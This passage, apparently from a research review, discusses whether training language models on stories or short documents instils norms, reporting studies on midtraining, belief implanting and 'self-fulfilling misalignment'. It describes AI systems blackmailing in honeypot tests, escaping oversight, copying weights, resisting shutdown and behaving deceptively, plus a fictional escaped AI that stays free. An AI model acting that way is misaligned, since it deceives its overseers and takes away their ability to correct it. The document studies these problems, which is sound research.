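A model that picked at random would choose the bad action half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% doesn't show much tendency towards misconduct. That model also had the strongest bias towards the first option, and because the researchers asked every question in both orders, that bias alone pulls its score towards 50%. The rise from 45% to 51% is therefore weak evidence that bad examples corrupt a model. The 67% and 74% from later training are much better evidence, because guessing wouldn't produce scores that far above 50%.

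The filtered model had seen almost no text about AI, yet it chose the good action 69% of the time on the first set of questions and 78% on the second. It may have relied on what it had learned about decent behaviour in people, which would be some evidence that norms carry over from ordinary text. But it scored worse than the ordinary model on a personality test for traits such as psychopathy, and Tice and colleagues think it had learned little about how an AI should behave and was closer to guessing.

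Post-training narrowed the differences between the models but didn't remove them. All the models went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies. With a prompt describing the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples throughout. The model given bad examples throughout also did better than the ordinary one, possibly because post-training can more easily suppress conduct that a model already represents clearly. But some of the harm lasted when the bad examples came later in training.

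All of these results measure which option a model picks, A or B, which is at best a stated intention and not evidence of how it would act. The bad option is also easy to identify. GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, chose it less than 1% of the time when told to be harmless and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

### Huckleberry Finn and the kindly machine

For the appendix, the researchers replaced the short documents with fiction. They used two collections from Hyperstition, a project named after the idea that a fiction can help make itself come true.

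The first contained 5,219 novel-length works, 881 million tokens in all, which retell existing plots with a well-behaved AI added. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a loyal AI companion. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, the project's organiser, Aaron, explains that he borrowed plots because the models that wrote the books were bad at stopping at the right point and keeping track of what they had set up. He got the first 2,000 or so outlines by asking chatbots to summarise popular public-domain fiction, and the rest from a collection of plot summaries. Each book also had to include three random storytelling tropes.

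Stories with borrowed plots also carry the lessons of the originals. In Huckleberry Finn, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery even though everyone has taught him that this is wrong, and a model could easily learn more from that than from the companion's good manners. Also, the AI often isn't the main character.

The second collection had 28,872 stories, or 346 million tokens, about an invented being. Aaron planned it as an angelic helper who loves humanity and keeps to Anthropic's constitution under pressure, though he said he didn't really expect the idea to work. The stories are set anywhere from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression, and the being might be a hero, an adviser or a member of the household. The researchers gave it a name that was a new token, found nowhere else in the training data. The name therefore had no existing associations with fictional AIs such as HAL 9000, and the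 model could learn about the being only from the stories.

Some principles were awkward to turn into fiction. The Hyperstition team had trouble getting models to write stories against racism because the obvious villain is a racist. This matters because breaking a norm often makes it visible, as with the Yukaghir hunter and his hidden elk.

Tice's team added each collection to the midtraining of a model without other AI text. Both collections did much worse than the short documents, which brought the same kind of model down to 2.3%. But when the prompt told the model trained on the second collection that it was the invented being, it chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model did.

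Doing better than the ordinary model is a weak test of the stories. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, but filtering alone had already reduced this to 31%, and the models trained on stories had the same filtering. A rate of 38%, for example, would count as an improvement even if the stories had made things worse. A fairer baseline would be the filtered model without any stories, told that it was an unfamiliar but kind being.

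### Why did the stories do worse?

Tice and colleagues suggest that too little of the text in fiction is about an AI's decisions. Most of a novel is scenery, plot and other people, while the short documents are about an AI's decision from beginning to end. The novels average about 169,000 tokens, the stories about 12,000, and the short documents about 740.

The gap may exist because the stories contained too little direct description of how the being should behave. One of the researchers guessed that they had perhaps a twentieth as much per token as the short documents. If so, 346 million tokens of stories contain about as much of it as 17 million tokens of short documents. The models trained on short documents got close to their final scores early in midtraining, but they had already seen about 84 million tokens by the first checkpoint. The obvious test is to train a model on only 17 million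 tokens of the short documents, but nobody has published results for that amount.

The Hyperstition team also became more pessimistic about fiction. They thought a model needed far more repetition than their stories contained, even though the stories were already too repetitive for people to enjoy. They proposed trying something closer to television for toddlers. Forager storytellers also repeat the important parts of their stories.

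Another possible reason is that the short documents resembled the test. The researchers had written thousands of documents for each of the 2,671 questions, whereas Huckleberry Finn has little to do with topics like designing a successor. The results on the textbook questions rule out simple memorisation, because those questions had no matching documents and the scores improved just as much. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same concerns, such as deception and the pursuit of power, so training on documents written for the first set could still have given an advantage on the second.

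The personality test was less closely related to the documents. Good examples lowered the scores for psychopathy and manipulativeness but hardly changed broader traits such as agreeableness. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained a model on 230,000 of the same short documents (about 340 million tokens) and then post-trained it to reason. The benefit did not carry over to realistic conversations and agent tasks. This makes the short documents look less effective, but it doesn't show that stories work better, because OpenAI didn't test the novels.

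The third suggestion is that a model of this size can't generalize from kindness in everyday life to restraint when the stakes are high. The number of weights can't be the whole problem, because Lowet and Kurzeja's mixture of stories and advice worked on an even smaller model. But their model was a finished product and probably much more capable than one trained on 550 billion tokens, so capability could still matter.

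The filtering may have made this leap harder. Before training on the stories, the researchers had removed nearly all text from which a model could learn what it means to copy its own weights or escape oversight. The short documents restored some of that knowledge by describing both options and their consequences, which a novel set on the Mississippi doesn't do. A model could have absorbed the companion's kindness and still not have understood which answer was the kind one. Training a model with ordinary knowledge of AI on the novels would test this, but all the fiction runs used filtered text.

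### Some of the plain descriptions were stories

The short documents in the appendix included science fiction passages and film synopses as well as news articles and lectures, so the appendix doesn't compare stories with descriptions. In one synopsis, an AI called Lumen has to choose between giving its successors good values and making them powerful. A mixture that works can evidently include narrative, at least when the narrative is short and sticks to the decision. The paper doesn't report separate results for the fictional documents, so they may have helped as much as the textbook chapters or not at all.

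One of the published samples suggests why the stories might have helped less. In a passage from an imaginary thriller, an AI has escaped human control. It considers attacking its makers before they can attack it, decides against this, and resolves to reflect on its purpose. It never hands back control or tells anyone that it has escaped. The researchers classed this as a good example, and it is one compared with conquest, but a model could reasonably conclude that a thoughtful AI is entitled to stay free. The textbook chapter about the security gap doesn't have this ambiguity. One sample can't show how common the problem is, but the mistake is easy to make in fiction, because a character's inner struggle is more interesting than the act of reporting a problem.

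### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Anthropic's stories seem to contradict these findings, but the two teams did very different things.

| | Fiction in *Alignment Pretraining* | Anthropic's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 881 million and 346 million | 14 million and about 30 million |
| Average length | 169,000 and 12,000 tokens | about 2,500 tokens in the later set |
| Well-behaved character | AI companion, or an invented being | AI with the values Anthropic wants for Claude |
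| Model | 6.9 billion weights, AI text filtered out | Claude models of small and middling size |
| Test | choice between two written options | staged scenarios, some with tools such as email |
| Compared with | short documents about AI conduct | the same training without the stories |

Anthropic found that adding stories was better than not adding them, while Tice's team found that novels and long stories were worse than short documents. Both can be true, because stories can help even if short documents help more.

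Anthropic saw a clear improvement from a small fraction of the amount Hyperstition supplied, which is also evidence against the idea that fiction is always too thin to work. Anthropic's later stories were short enough that the AI's reasoning could take up much of the text. Of the differences between the collections, I would test length and focus first. But Claude is also far more capable than the other models, and it had not lost its knowledge of AI, so the same novels might have worked better in Claude.

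### A fairer comparison

A better experiment would start from a single set of incidents in which a character keeps or breaks a norm. Researchers would write each incident as a full story, a summary of that story, and a plain description that gives the reason for the rule. They would also need stories with the same characters and settings but no norm at stake, to test whether any fiction has an effect. As a step in this direction, Tice and colleagues propose writing stories about the invented being from the same scenarios as the short documents.

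The researchers would then have to decide whether to match the stories and descriptions by number of tokens or by number of incidents. If they matched tokens, the descriptions would cover many more incidents, and the result would show which kind of text is the better choice for a developer training on a fixed number of tokens. If they matched incidents, the stories would take up far more tokens, and the result would show whether the extra detail teaches anything. Stories could do worse than descriptions when tokens are matched but better when incidents are matched. That would mean that narrative does help a model learn a norm, but that developers can get the same benefit with fewer tokens by describing more cases.

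The tests should differ from both the stories and the descriptions, and should record what the model does. For example, a model trained on texts about borrowed axes and saws could be tested as an agent on a colleague's computer, with a reason to keep it longer than agreed. Several training runs for each condition would show how much of any difference is due to chance. The experiment doesn't require training a new model from scratch, because the short documents had their largest effect in a final stage of only 1 billion tokens, half of them repeated from midtraining.

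Developers can combine different kinds of text. Anthropic found that documents explaining a set of rules, followed by examples of good conduct, worked better than the examples alone, with either 1,250 or 80,000 examples.

TF1-EN-3M, a public collection from 2025, contains three million machine-written English fables, each built from a character, a trait, a setting, a conflict, a resolution and a moral. Because these elements are known for every fable, researchers could turn each one into a matching plain description. So far, the collection's creators have used a language model to grade the fables' grammar, creativity, clarity of moral and fit to the template. Those grades don't measure how a model behaves after training on the fables.

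## Which norms carry over to new situations, and do they survive later training?

Norms learned from stories are of little use if a model can't apply them to anything else. The classifiers trained on *Goofus & Gallant* were much worse at judging science fiction than the comic. An assistant also goes through a lot of training after pretraining, which could undo what it learned from stories. Researchers tested for both problems in 2026, but they mostly used memos, reports and blog posts about a rule, and only occasionally anything like a story.

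These experiments are still relevant to stories, because a model learns from both stories and memos by predicting the next token. If thousands of memos about one rule can't make it last through later training, a few stories that only imply the rule probably can't either. Success with memos is weaker evidence about stories, since a story may leave the rule too vague for the model to learn.

### Charter or profit

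In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a port where AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. A clerk can either follow a charter that shares out the work or hire the cheapest crew. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill, holds any specialty the voyage needs and has made fewer than three voyages that week. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, with three more rules for breaking ties. The charter never mentions money, so the two policies pick the same crew only some of the time.

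The researchers midtrained one copy of a model on documents about clerks who follow the charter, another on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a third on unrelated text. After some general training as an assistant, each copy was trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. These examples fit both policies, so they can't show which one the assistant is following. The test used voyages on which the two policies led to different choices.

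In these tests, GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, chose the crew the charter called for 90% of the time after being trained on the charter documents. After being trained on the profit documents, it chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, so that the assistant violated the charter by picking a cheaper crew. After this change, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

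The table shows how often three models chose the charter's crew.

| Documents | Later examples | GLM-4.5-Air | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% | 75% | 65% |
| Unrelated | All ambiguous | 37% | 43% | 22% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% | 5% | 9% |
| Unrelated | 2% favour profit | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| Unrelated | 2% favour the charter | 77% | 85% | 65% |

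After the 164 contrary examples, the charter documents made almost no difference to the two Gemma models and only a small one to GLM. In the last row, models trained on 164 clear examples and no charter documents followed the charter about as often as models trained on 50 or 190 million tokens of documents and no clear examples.

Only 2% of the examples went against the charter, but the collapse is less strange than it seems because the other 98% gave no evidence either way. In the persona selection model's odds formula, if the odds start at 9 to 1 that the assistant is a charter-follower, and a profit-seeker would make the cheaper choice nine times as often as a charter-follower, then the first of the 164 contrary examples makes the odds even and the second reverses them.

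But most of the documents' influence disappeared when Baines and colleagues made 10% of the examples favour the charter and 10% favour profit. On the account above, the two equal sets should have cancelled out and left that influence intact. Perhaps the model learned that clerks sometimes favour the charter and sometimes favour profit.

Using a billion tokens of documents instead of 190 million raised GLM's rate after the contrary examples only from 13% to 17%. Most of these results come from a single training run in one invented setting, and AI companies may have better methods. Still, real post-training data is bound to contain some examples that contradict what a developer wants, so the weakness is likely to matter in practice.

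### Knowing the charter without following it

In conversation, the GLM model that had abandoned the charter was hard to tell apart from the one that still followed it. Baines and colleagues gave both models a multiple-choice quiz on the charter, asked how they would pick a crew, and asked about situations outside the invented port, such as whether a supplier who is owed the next order under a fairness policy should get it when another supplier is cheaper. The two models scored nearly the same. Both could state the norm and use it to judge cases, although only the model that still followed the charter usually acted on it.

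The charter also had less influence on conduct when the researchers replaced the later examples with reinforcement learning. They rewarded a Gemma 4 model for correct answers to the same kind of ambiguous assignment. The charter-trained version, when it answered without reasoning first, chose the charter's crew only about 8 percentage points more often than the version trained on unrelated text. When it reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter that it had seen only in midtraining, but then hired the cheapest crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

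Anthropic's constitutional documents kept their influence through reinforcement learning, but the rewards in that training favoured the same conduct as the documents. In the port, by contrast, the rewards favoured neither the charter nor profit.

### Do reasons and early training help?

Li and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* is the main evidence that training a model on documents can determine how it generalises from later training. They trained two copies of a model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, affordability in one case and a liking for American things in the other. They then trained both copies on the preferences themselves, and each copy generalised them according to the reason in its documents.

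One doubt about this result is that documents praising American things might make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models and calculated how much the combination added:

extra effect = T(documents and chats) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

T measures how strongly the model shows the wider value, such as favouring American things. In the chats, the assistant prefers some cheeses to others. A positive result means that the documents changed what the model learned from the chats. Of the twelve results, one for each of two values in six models, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the effect for American things but not for affordability, while Mistral Nemo showed it for affordability but not for American things.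 The effect therefore seems real, but a developer couldn't count on it in any particular model.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tried to make values last by introducing them from the start of pretraining. The researchers inserted remarks averaging 53 tokens into about 10% of the documents. They chose half of these documents because a classifier had flagged them as harmful. In each remark, the future assistant commented in the first person on what it had just read, guided by a 35-article constitution. A Jicarilla elder does something similar when interrupting a tale to tell children not to be foolish like Coyote.

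After post-training, a model with 3 billion weights chose the option that fitted the constitution in 66.7% of test questions, compared with 55.2% for an ordinary model. It also chose the harmful or dishonest option about 18 percentage points less often in dilemmas unlike anything in its training. Adding the same remarks only at the end of pretraining didn't help with the dilemmas. In *Alignment Pretraining*, by contrast, good examples added only late in training made models choose the bad action much less often. The two teams used different kinds of text and different tests, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

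The early remarks also had some lasting effect. When the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model still cited that article 21% as often as usual. This shows that something from pretraining carried over to the assistant, though citing a rule doesn't mean the model follows it. Training on 60,000 chemistry examples then lowered every model's scores, but the models that had seen the remarks from the start stayed ahead. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples largely prevented the decline. The researchers haven't tested whether the values survive reinforcement learning.

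The improvement on dilemmas also required post-training replies that expressed the same character as the remarks. A developer who adds good stories to pretraining might therefore see little benefit if the later chat examples portray a different sort of assistant.

### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, followed one value, concern for animals, through training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on fewer than 3,000 machine-written documents in the style of institutional reports. The documents presented concern for animals as something that competent institutions and AI systems naturally show, and contained no instructions to care about animals. This is closer to a descriptive norm than an injunctive one.

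This model scored 77% on a 26-question test about animal welfare. A model trained on questions and compassionate answers scored 40%, but the comparison is uneven because that model was trained on only 0.19 million tokens, compared with 5.12 million for the first.

The advantage faded quickly. After 2,500 examples of ordinary instructions unrelated to animals, the first model scored 47.9% and the second 41.7%. After 5,000, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, a difference that could be chance. The second model had improved without learning anything more about animals, so the test must partly measure how well a model answers questions in general. But that can't explain why the first model fell from 77% to 52%.

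Brazilek and Tidmarsh list survival through later training among their contributions, which doesn't fit these figures. A different comparison supports the claim better. Models trained on the animal documents showed more compassion towards people than models trained on documents about urban density, although the animal documents never mentioned people. The value had apparently spread from animals to humans, and some of this effect lasted, since the difference was still significant after further training.

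The scores warrant some caution because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers, and nobody had checked its grades against those of human experts. When the researchers had three models write the documents, Gemini's produced the highest score (46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok 4 Fast). Its documents may have been better, or it may have given higher grades to answers that resembled its own writing.

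The order of training may also matter. In the comparison with questions and answers, the researchers added the documents to a finished assistant model, whereas Tice and colleagues, who found more lasting effects, trained theirs from scratch.

### Norms that the model has seen someone follow

A developer can't provide examples for every situation, so a useful norm has to work in situations that later training doesn't cover. Baines and colleagues tested this by leaving two of the charter's seven rules out of the later examples. The omitted rules were the limit of three voyages a week and a tie-break in favour of crews that had deferred more voyages that quarter. This time, all the examples clearly followed the charter.

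The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, even without the documents. For the two rules that weren't demonstrated, the documents raised compliance, but only from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in the larger Gemma 3 model.

Learning some rules can even weaken others. The same team midtrained models on an imaginary programming language, Python 4, with eight unusual rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. They then gave the models example code that used only four of the rules. GLM's use of those four rose from 76% to 91%, while its use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%.

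The result most relevant to stories comes from removing worked cases from the charter documents. About half of the documents worked through particular cases, and the rest only described the rules. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two omitted rules with the same amount of description, the documents helped less in both models. In a separate experiment with the smaller Gemma 3 model, they removed worked cases for every rule and went back to ambiguous examples. Documents with worked cases had raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, but description alone raised it only to 37%.

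One of the worked cases is almost a story. A clerk gives a voyage to the crew Foxstar because of its registry number, although the crew Pearltide has deferred more voyages and should come first. A supervisor corrects the record to name Pearltide. As in many folktales, someone breaks the rule and the response shows what it was. The corresponding descriptive memo explains the tie-break in general terms but also includes a brief hypothetical case, so the two kinds of document aren't completely distinct.

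This suggests that stories have an advantage over abstract descriptions, because they show conduct in particular circumstances. But the worked memos also state the rule, which the tale of the rusty axe never does. They show how to compare several numbers in the right order, as the charter requires of a clerk, while "Return what you borrow" needs no such practice. The memos were also about AI clerks, the role the model later had to play, whereas most stories are about people.

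Who comments on the conduct may matter too. In a small version of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, first-person remarks raised the model's score on the constitution, while third-person remarks, the kind most narrators make, left it close to an ordinary model's. However, even the gain from first-person remarks was modest at this size (37% compared with 26%, where guessing would score 25%), and the human advisers in *Story Imprinting* influenced an assistant that made no first-person remarks.

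### Widely shared and local norms

None of these experiments compared matching models, one trained on a norm that most societies share and the other on a norm that few do. Some results fit the idea that widely shared norms survive later training better. Baines and colleagues retrained one of Li and colleagues' Qwen models, replacing 2% of its examples of good conduct with bad ones. The model that had been trained on documents about its rules misbehaved in 31% of honeypot tests, compared with 65% for one that had not. The documents still had a clear effect, whereas the charter documents had only a small one after 2% of contrary examples. This may be because much of a model's pretraining data supports honesty and avoiding harm, while only the charter documents support the rules of an imaginary port.

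Another possible explanation is that the remaining 98% of the Qwen examples showed good conduct, while the remaining 98% in the port were ambiguous. When 20% of the examples were bad, the Qwen model with the documents misbehaved 67% of the time, as often as before the training.

Documents can also teach rules that go beyond common sense. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the early remarks helped most, by about 18 points, on questions that a small model usually got wrong without seeing the constitution. One such question is about persuading households to compost. Many campaigners would consider it normal to use a door tag telling residents that most of their neighbours already compost, but the constitution rules this out because it relies on shame.

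The customs of a particular society probably fare worse. Models already underestimate how much everyday norms differ between countries. A custom known from a few local stories would have to survive post-training examples that mostly reflect other customs, and in the port, very few contrary examples were enough to change what the model did.

Comparing norms directly would require a separate model for each norm. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) uses this kind of design, with 5,000 prompts and a separate round of training for each of 66 values from a constitution. Researchers could do the same with stories, using some norms that are nearly universal and others that are local.

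### Norms that cost something to follow

Returning an axe is harder when you still have a tree to fell. In the port, the charter's crew cost on average about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew, and Baines and colleagues varied this difference to see when the models would stop paying it.

After further training on ambiguous examples, the charter-trained GLM model followed the charter at about the same rate regardless of the extra cost. After training that included the 2% of examples that favoured profit, it followed the charter much less often as the extra cost rose. A test in which following the norm costs little could therefore make a weakened norm look stronger than it is.

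The higher price came out of the shipping company's profits, so following the charter didn't stop the model from completing its task. In honeypot tests, behaving well can mean failing at a goal or accepting shutdown, and Anthropic's stories still made blackmail less common. But those tests used fixed scenarios rather than gradually raising the stakes, so they can't show how much temptation would make a model abandon a norm it had learned from stories.

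## How do genre conventions distort what a model learns?

Fiction is a biased record of how people behave because plots need someone to be tempted, and usually someone to give in. A farmer who borrows an axe and returns it the next morning does not provide a plot. This bias affects a model's own conduct only if the model treats stories the same way as other text.

### What stories exaggerate and leave out

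A small calculation shows how large the bias could be. Suppose borrowers fail to return things in a share p of cases, and a storyteller is k times as likely to tell of a failure as of a return. The share of borrowing stories in which the borrower fails is then:

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If one borrower in 100 fails and failures are 50 times as likely as successes to become stories, about a third of the stories will be about failures. These numbers are invented, but stories would roughly match the real failure rate only if failures were at most slightly more likely than successes to become stories.

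The best corpus evidence comes from Johnson and colleagues' map of web text, in which books from Project Gutenberg scored high on conflict and Wikipedia scored low. But the map doesn't show whether a conflict involves a broken norm, and it has no measure of real life to compare the books with. Nobody seems to have counted how often characters in models' training data break norms, or checked whether villains get more space than decent people, though trickster tales do give most of their space to the trickster.

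Fiction may not reward virtue more reliably than life does. The moral of the fable of the wolf and the crane is not to expect a reward, and Michalopoulos and Xue found that societies differ in how often their tales punish the trickster. In the text adventures that Hendrycks and colleagues labelled, about a sixth of the actions that earned points in expert walkthroughs were immoral. If stories do usually reward virtue, a model might learn to be honest only when honesty is rewarded, which would prepare it poorly for a honeypot test, where honesty brings no reward.

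Ordinary compliance is the hardest thing to look for in a corpus because writers don't mention it, and nobody seems to have counted it. Eriksson and colleagues' survey offers an indirect hint, since the models they tested were worst at estimating norms for unremarkable acts such as talking or reading a newspaper. The models also overestimated how strict people are, as one might expect if their training text mostly mentions behaviour when somebody objects to it.

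Because fiction shows people breaking norms more often than they do in life, it should distort what a model learns about how people behave (descriptive norms) more than what it learns about what they approve of (injunctive norms). A hundred novels about adultery give a false idea of how common it is, but if the other characters are outraged, the novels accurately convey that people disapprove.

Fiction may also make characters too consistent. Real people can cheat on their taxes and still be kind to their neighbours, but a character who cheats in the first chapter often turns out to be a villain. A model that has learned this pattern might behave badly in other ways once training has rewarded it for cheating at one thing. Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe an experiment by Anthropic researchers that is consistent with this. Exploiting badly scored tasks stopped leading to wider misconduct when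 the researchers used documents that broke the link between such exploits and being bad. A similar attempt by Jose and Stastny failed, so the evidence is mixed.

Reading about many breaches in a row can change a model's tone, at least while the stories remain in the prompt. Yu and colleagues gave models a long series of stories about betrayal, bullying and abandonment, then asked them to act as counsellors. Several became colder towards vulnerable users and more accepting of defeat. They began to treat emotional suffering as an unavoidable by-product of institutional pressure. The models didn't usually give violent or illegal instructions, so ordinary safety filters would have missed the change. As in their multiple-choice tests, though, the researchers didn't compare these results with the effect of neutral stories.

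A good text predictor can learn separately how people behave in fiction and in life. A library's annual report and a crime novel call for different predictions about whether someone returns a book, and training penalises a model that mixes them up. The model can still go wrong if it misidentifies the kind of text it is in, or if it applies what it learned from one kind to the other.

### Does a model discount what it reads as fiction?

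Reading a novel doesn't usually make people believe that its events happened. Researchers have tested whether the same is true of models by training them on invented claims with a label attached.

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 machine-written documents for each false claim, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. Some of the false claims were plausible (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air) and others were absurd (gravity weakens with the cube of distance). In one version, every document began by stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another, the opening also identified the false parts.

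These disclaimers weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. Even labelling the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan" affected only the absurd claims. When the researchers showed the model such a document and asked whether to trust it, the model easily recognised that it was false, but it didn't use this ability when it was trained on the documents.

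*Negation Neglect* (2026) measured how often models accepted a set of invented claims. The rate was 2.5% before training, 88.6% after training on documents with warnings that the claims were false, and 92.4% after training on the same kind of documents without warnings. The warnings therefore removed only about 4% of the increase.

The training objective may explain this. A document that begins with a warning and continues with three pages on methane-absorbing concrete gives the model a few words of warning to predict and hundreds of words written as if the claim were true. A denial should work better inside the claim itself, as in "Roman concrete does not absorb methane," because the model then learns to predict a true sentence.

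Slocum and colleagues found one method that prevented the model from believing the false claims. They trained it on chats instead of documents and began each chat with an instruction to pretend that the claims were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer stated the claims as facts. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary, truthful character. The same instruction at the top of a document reduced belief but didn't reliably prevent it.

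Signaling that a text is fiction, as "Once upon a time" does, does not seem to stop a model from adopting the characters' habits. Most of the models in *Story Imprinting* learned from stories that a user had asked for, which marks the text as fiction about as clearly as possible, but the assistant still adopted those habits.

Models can learn to discount some text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), researchers first trained a model on statements that each carried one of two tags. Only statements with one of the tags agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data. The researchers then trained the model on new statements, some with each tag, and it absorbed more of those with the reliable tag. So a label can lead a model to discount text if earlier training has taught it that text with this label tends not to match the rest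 of the data.

Language models may learn to treat fiction as reliable on some subjects and unreliable on others. Dragons conflict with the rest of the training data, but the manners in fiction mostly don't, because fictional characters say thank you and resent being cheated much as real people do. It would be sensible for a model to learn manners from fiction without learning that dragons exist. Nobody has tested whether models make this distinction.

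If models don't discount fiction, that also helps anyone who wants to teach them norms. The first stories Kutasov and colleagues used were clearly fictional, but they still improved conduct. A model that dismissed everything in a story wouldn't learn to imitate Coyote, but it also wouldn't learn anything from what happens to him.

### Showing bad conduct in order to condemn it

Believing a false claim is different from copying bad behaviour. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested whether a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, copies conduct that its training text warns against, using computer code with security flaws. The table shows how often the model wrote flawed code after each kind of training, on tasks that could be done either safely or unsafely.

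| Training material | Flawed code |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Flawed code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Flawed code marked "do not use" | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing mentions, as in fiction about hacking or news | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings did almost nothing to stop the model from copying the code. After this training, all its outputs included the warnings too. The model had learned that a warning comes before bad code, as it did in the training data, and not that a warning is a reason to write something else.

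Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one thirtieth, so each row probably covers about 30 outputs. If so, the difference between fiction and no training is seven flawed outputs against five, which could easily be chance. The gap between the marked and unmarked code is just as uncertain. The large effect of the marked code is much less likely to be chance, but it comes from one small model and one kind of task.

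These results suggest that a cautionary tale may teach a model to predict the behaviour it warns against. When a model predicts what the farmer does with the borrowed axe, it has only the text up to that point. In the tale he keeps it, so training makes that continuation more likely. The leaking roof and the neighbours' refusal come later. They train the model to predict what happens to people who keep borrowed axes, but they don't change what the farmer did earlier. A model could therefore learn both that villages punish bad borrowers and that borrowers keep axes.

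But a cautionary tale, unlike a warning label, connects conduct to its results and shows why people object to it, which gives a model material for judging new cases. A model that thinks about consequences before acting could then decide against keeping the axe. The warnings experiments can't tell us whether it would, because they didn't include consequences. For example, nobody in Enkhbayar's training data used the flawed code and lost their customers' passwords. An experiment could compare a misdeed that a story punishes, the same misdeed unpunished, and the same misdeed with a warning label, then test the model's own conduct. No such experiment seems to have been published. Cautionary tales had no detectable effect on children's honesty, but those children had already broken the rule.

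Even a rare lapse by an otherwise decent character can carry over to the assistant. In another experiment, *Story Imprinting* trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which a knowledgeable person gives advice. In 100 of them (1.7%), the other person turns rude, and the adviser responds with advice that is friendly in tone but subtly harmful. The trained assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. Models trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user. These stories weren't cautionary tales, however, because nobody caught the advisers.

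The simplest remedy would be to leave misconduct out of the stories, but some virtues are hard to show without it, as the Hyperstition team found with racism. *Special Persona Training*, the team's progress report on the stories about angelic helpers, reports that reducing the risk of human extinction was just as awkward to show, because the obvious antagonist was "Doctor Apocalypse". The team only sometimes found ways around this.

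A story can show patience or tact without a villain, by having a character deal with a delayed train or a grieving friend. A story about opposing racism usually has to depict racism, and the more convincing the writer makes the racist character, the more of the text trains the model to predict him. Anthropic's later stories mostly avoided this problem by putting good characters in ordinary, difficult conversations. That works for honesty and composure, but it leaves out situations where someone is deliberately doing harm.

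### Did science fiction teach assistants to rebel?

AI characters in fiction often turn evil by convention. Aaron's promise that the companion in the retold novels "doesn't turn evil in the third act" is funny because readers expect it to. The training data for AI assistants contains many such plots, and perhaps some assistants misbehave because they have learned that this is what AI does.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, set out this idea in 2025 under the name self-fulfilling misalignment. He worried that essays arguing that powerful AI will deceive its makers could have the same effect as novels and films, even if the essays were written to help prevent it. *Special Persona Training* describes its stories as a first test of a remedy Turner proposed, which was to give the model a benevolent character to identify with, unconnected to the AIs in fiction.

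In May 2026 Anthropic applied the idea to its own models. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company attributed Claude's blackmail mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov and colleagues are more tentative in their technical account, writing that the model most likely got its expectations about AI from science fiction.

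This explanation combines several claims that need different evidence. The broadest is that the blackmail came from pretraining rather than post-training. A narrower claim is that it came from text about AI in particular. The claim in the headlines, that it came from fiction about AI, is narrower still.

Kutasov and colleagues give some evidence for the broadest claim. They had considered two other explanations, that their safety training was accidentally rewarding blackmail or that training for other skills had spread into it. Further reinforcement learning improved a model's behavior even when they had given it no special documents beforehand, which they take as evidence against both explanations. It does count against the first. But they used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result is little evidence about what training on coding or other skills might have done.

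Adding examples of good or bad conduct by AI changed the models' choices in *Alignment Pretraining*, which is also evidence that text about AI matters. A more direct case occurred by accident. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that an Anthropic model behaved deceptively after training on published transcripts from research into deception, and that the company had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4 referred to Jones Foods, an invented poultry company from those transcripts. The model had plainly absorbed something from them, but they recorded an experiment in which an AI called Claude was speaking, so they match the assistant much more closely than any film robot does.

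There is little evidence against fiction specifically. The study that traced an assistant's wish not to be shut down to a story about a thirsty man dying in a desert also found a passage about HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, among the most influential texts. *Story Imprinting* also tested some stories about AI characters and found that they didn't influence the assistant significantly more than stories about people, though it describes this result as preliminary. If the result holds, a human blackmailer in a thriller may be as bad an example for a model as a rebellious computer.

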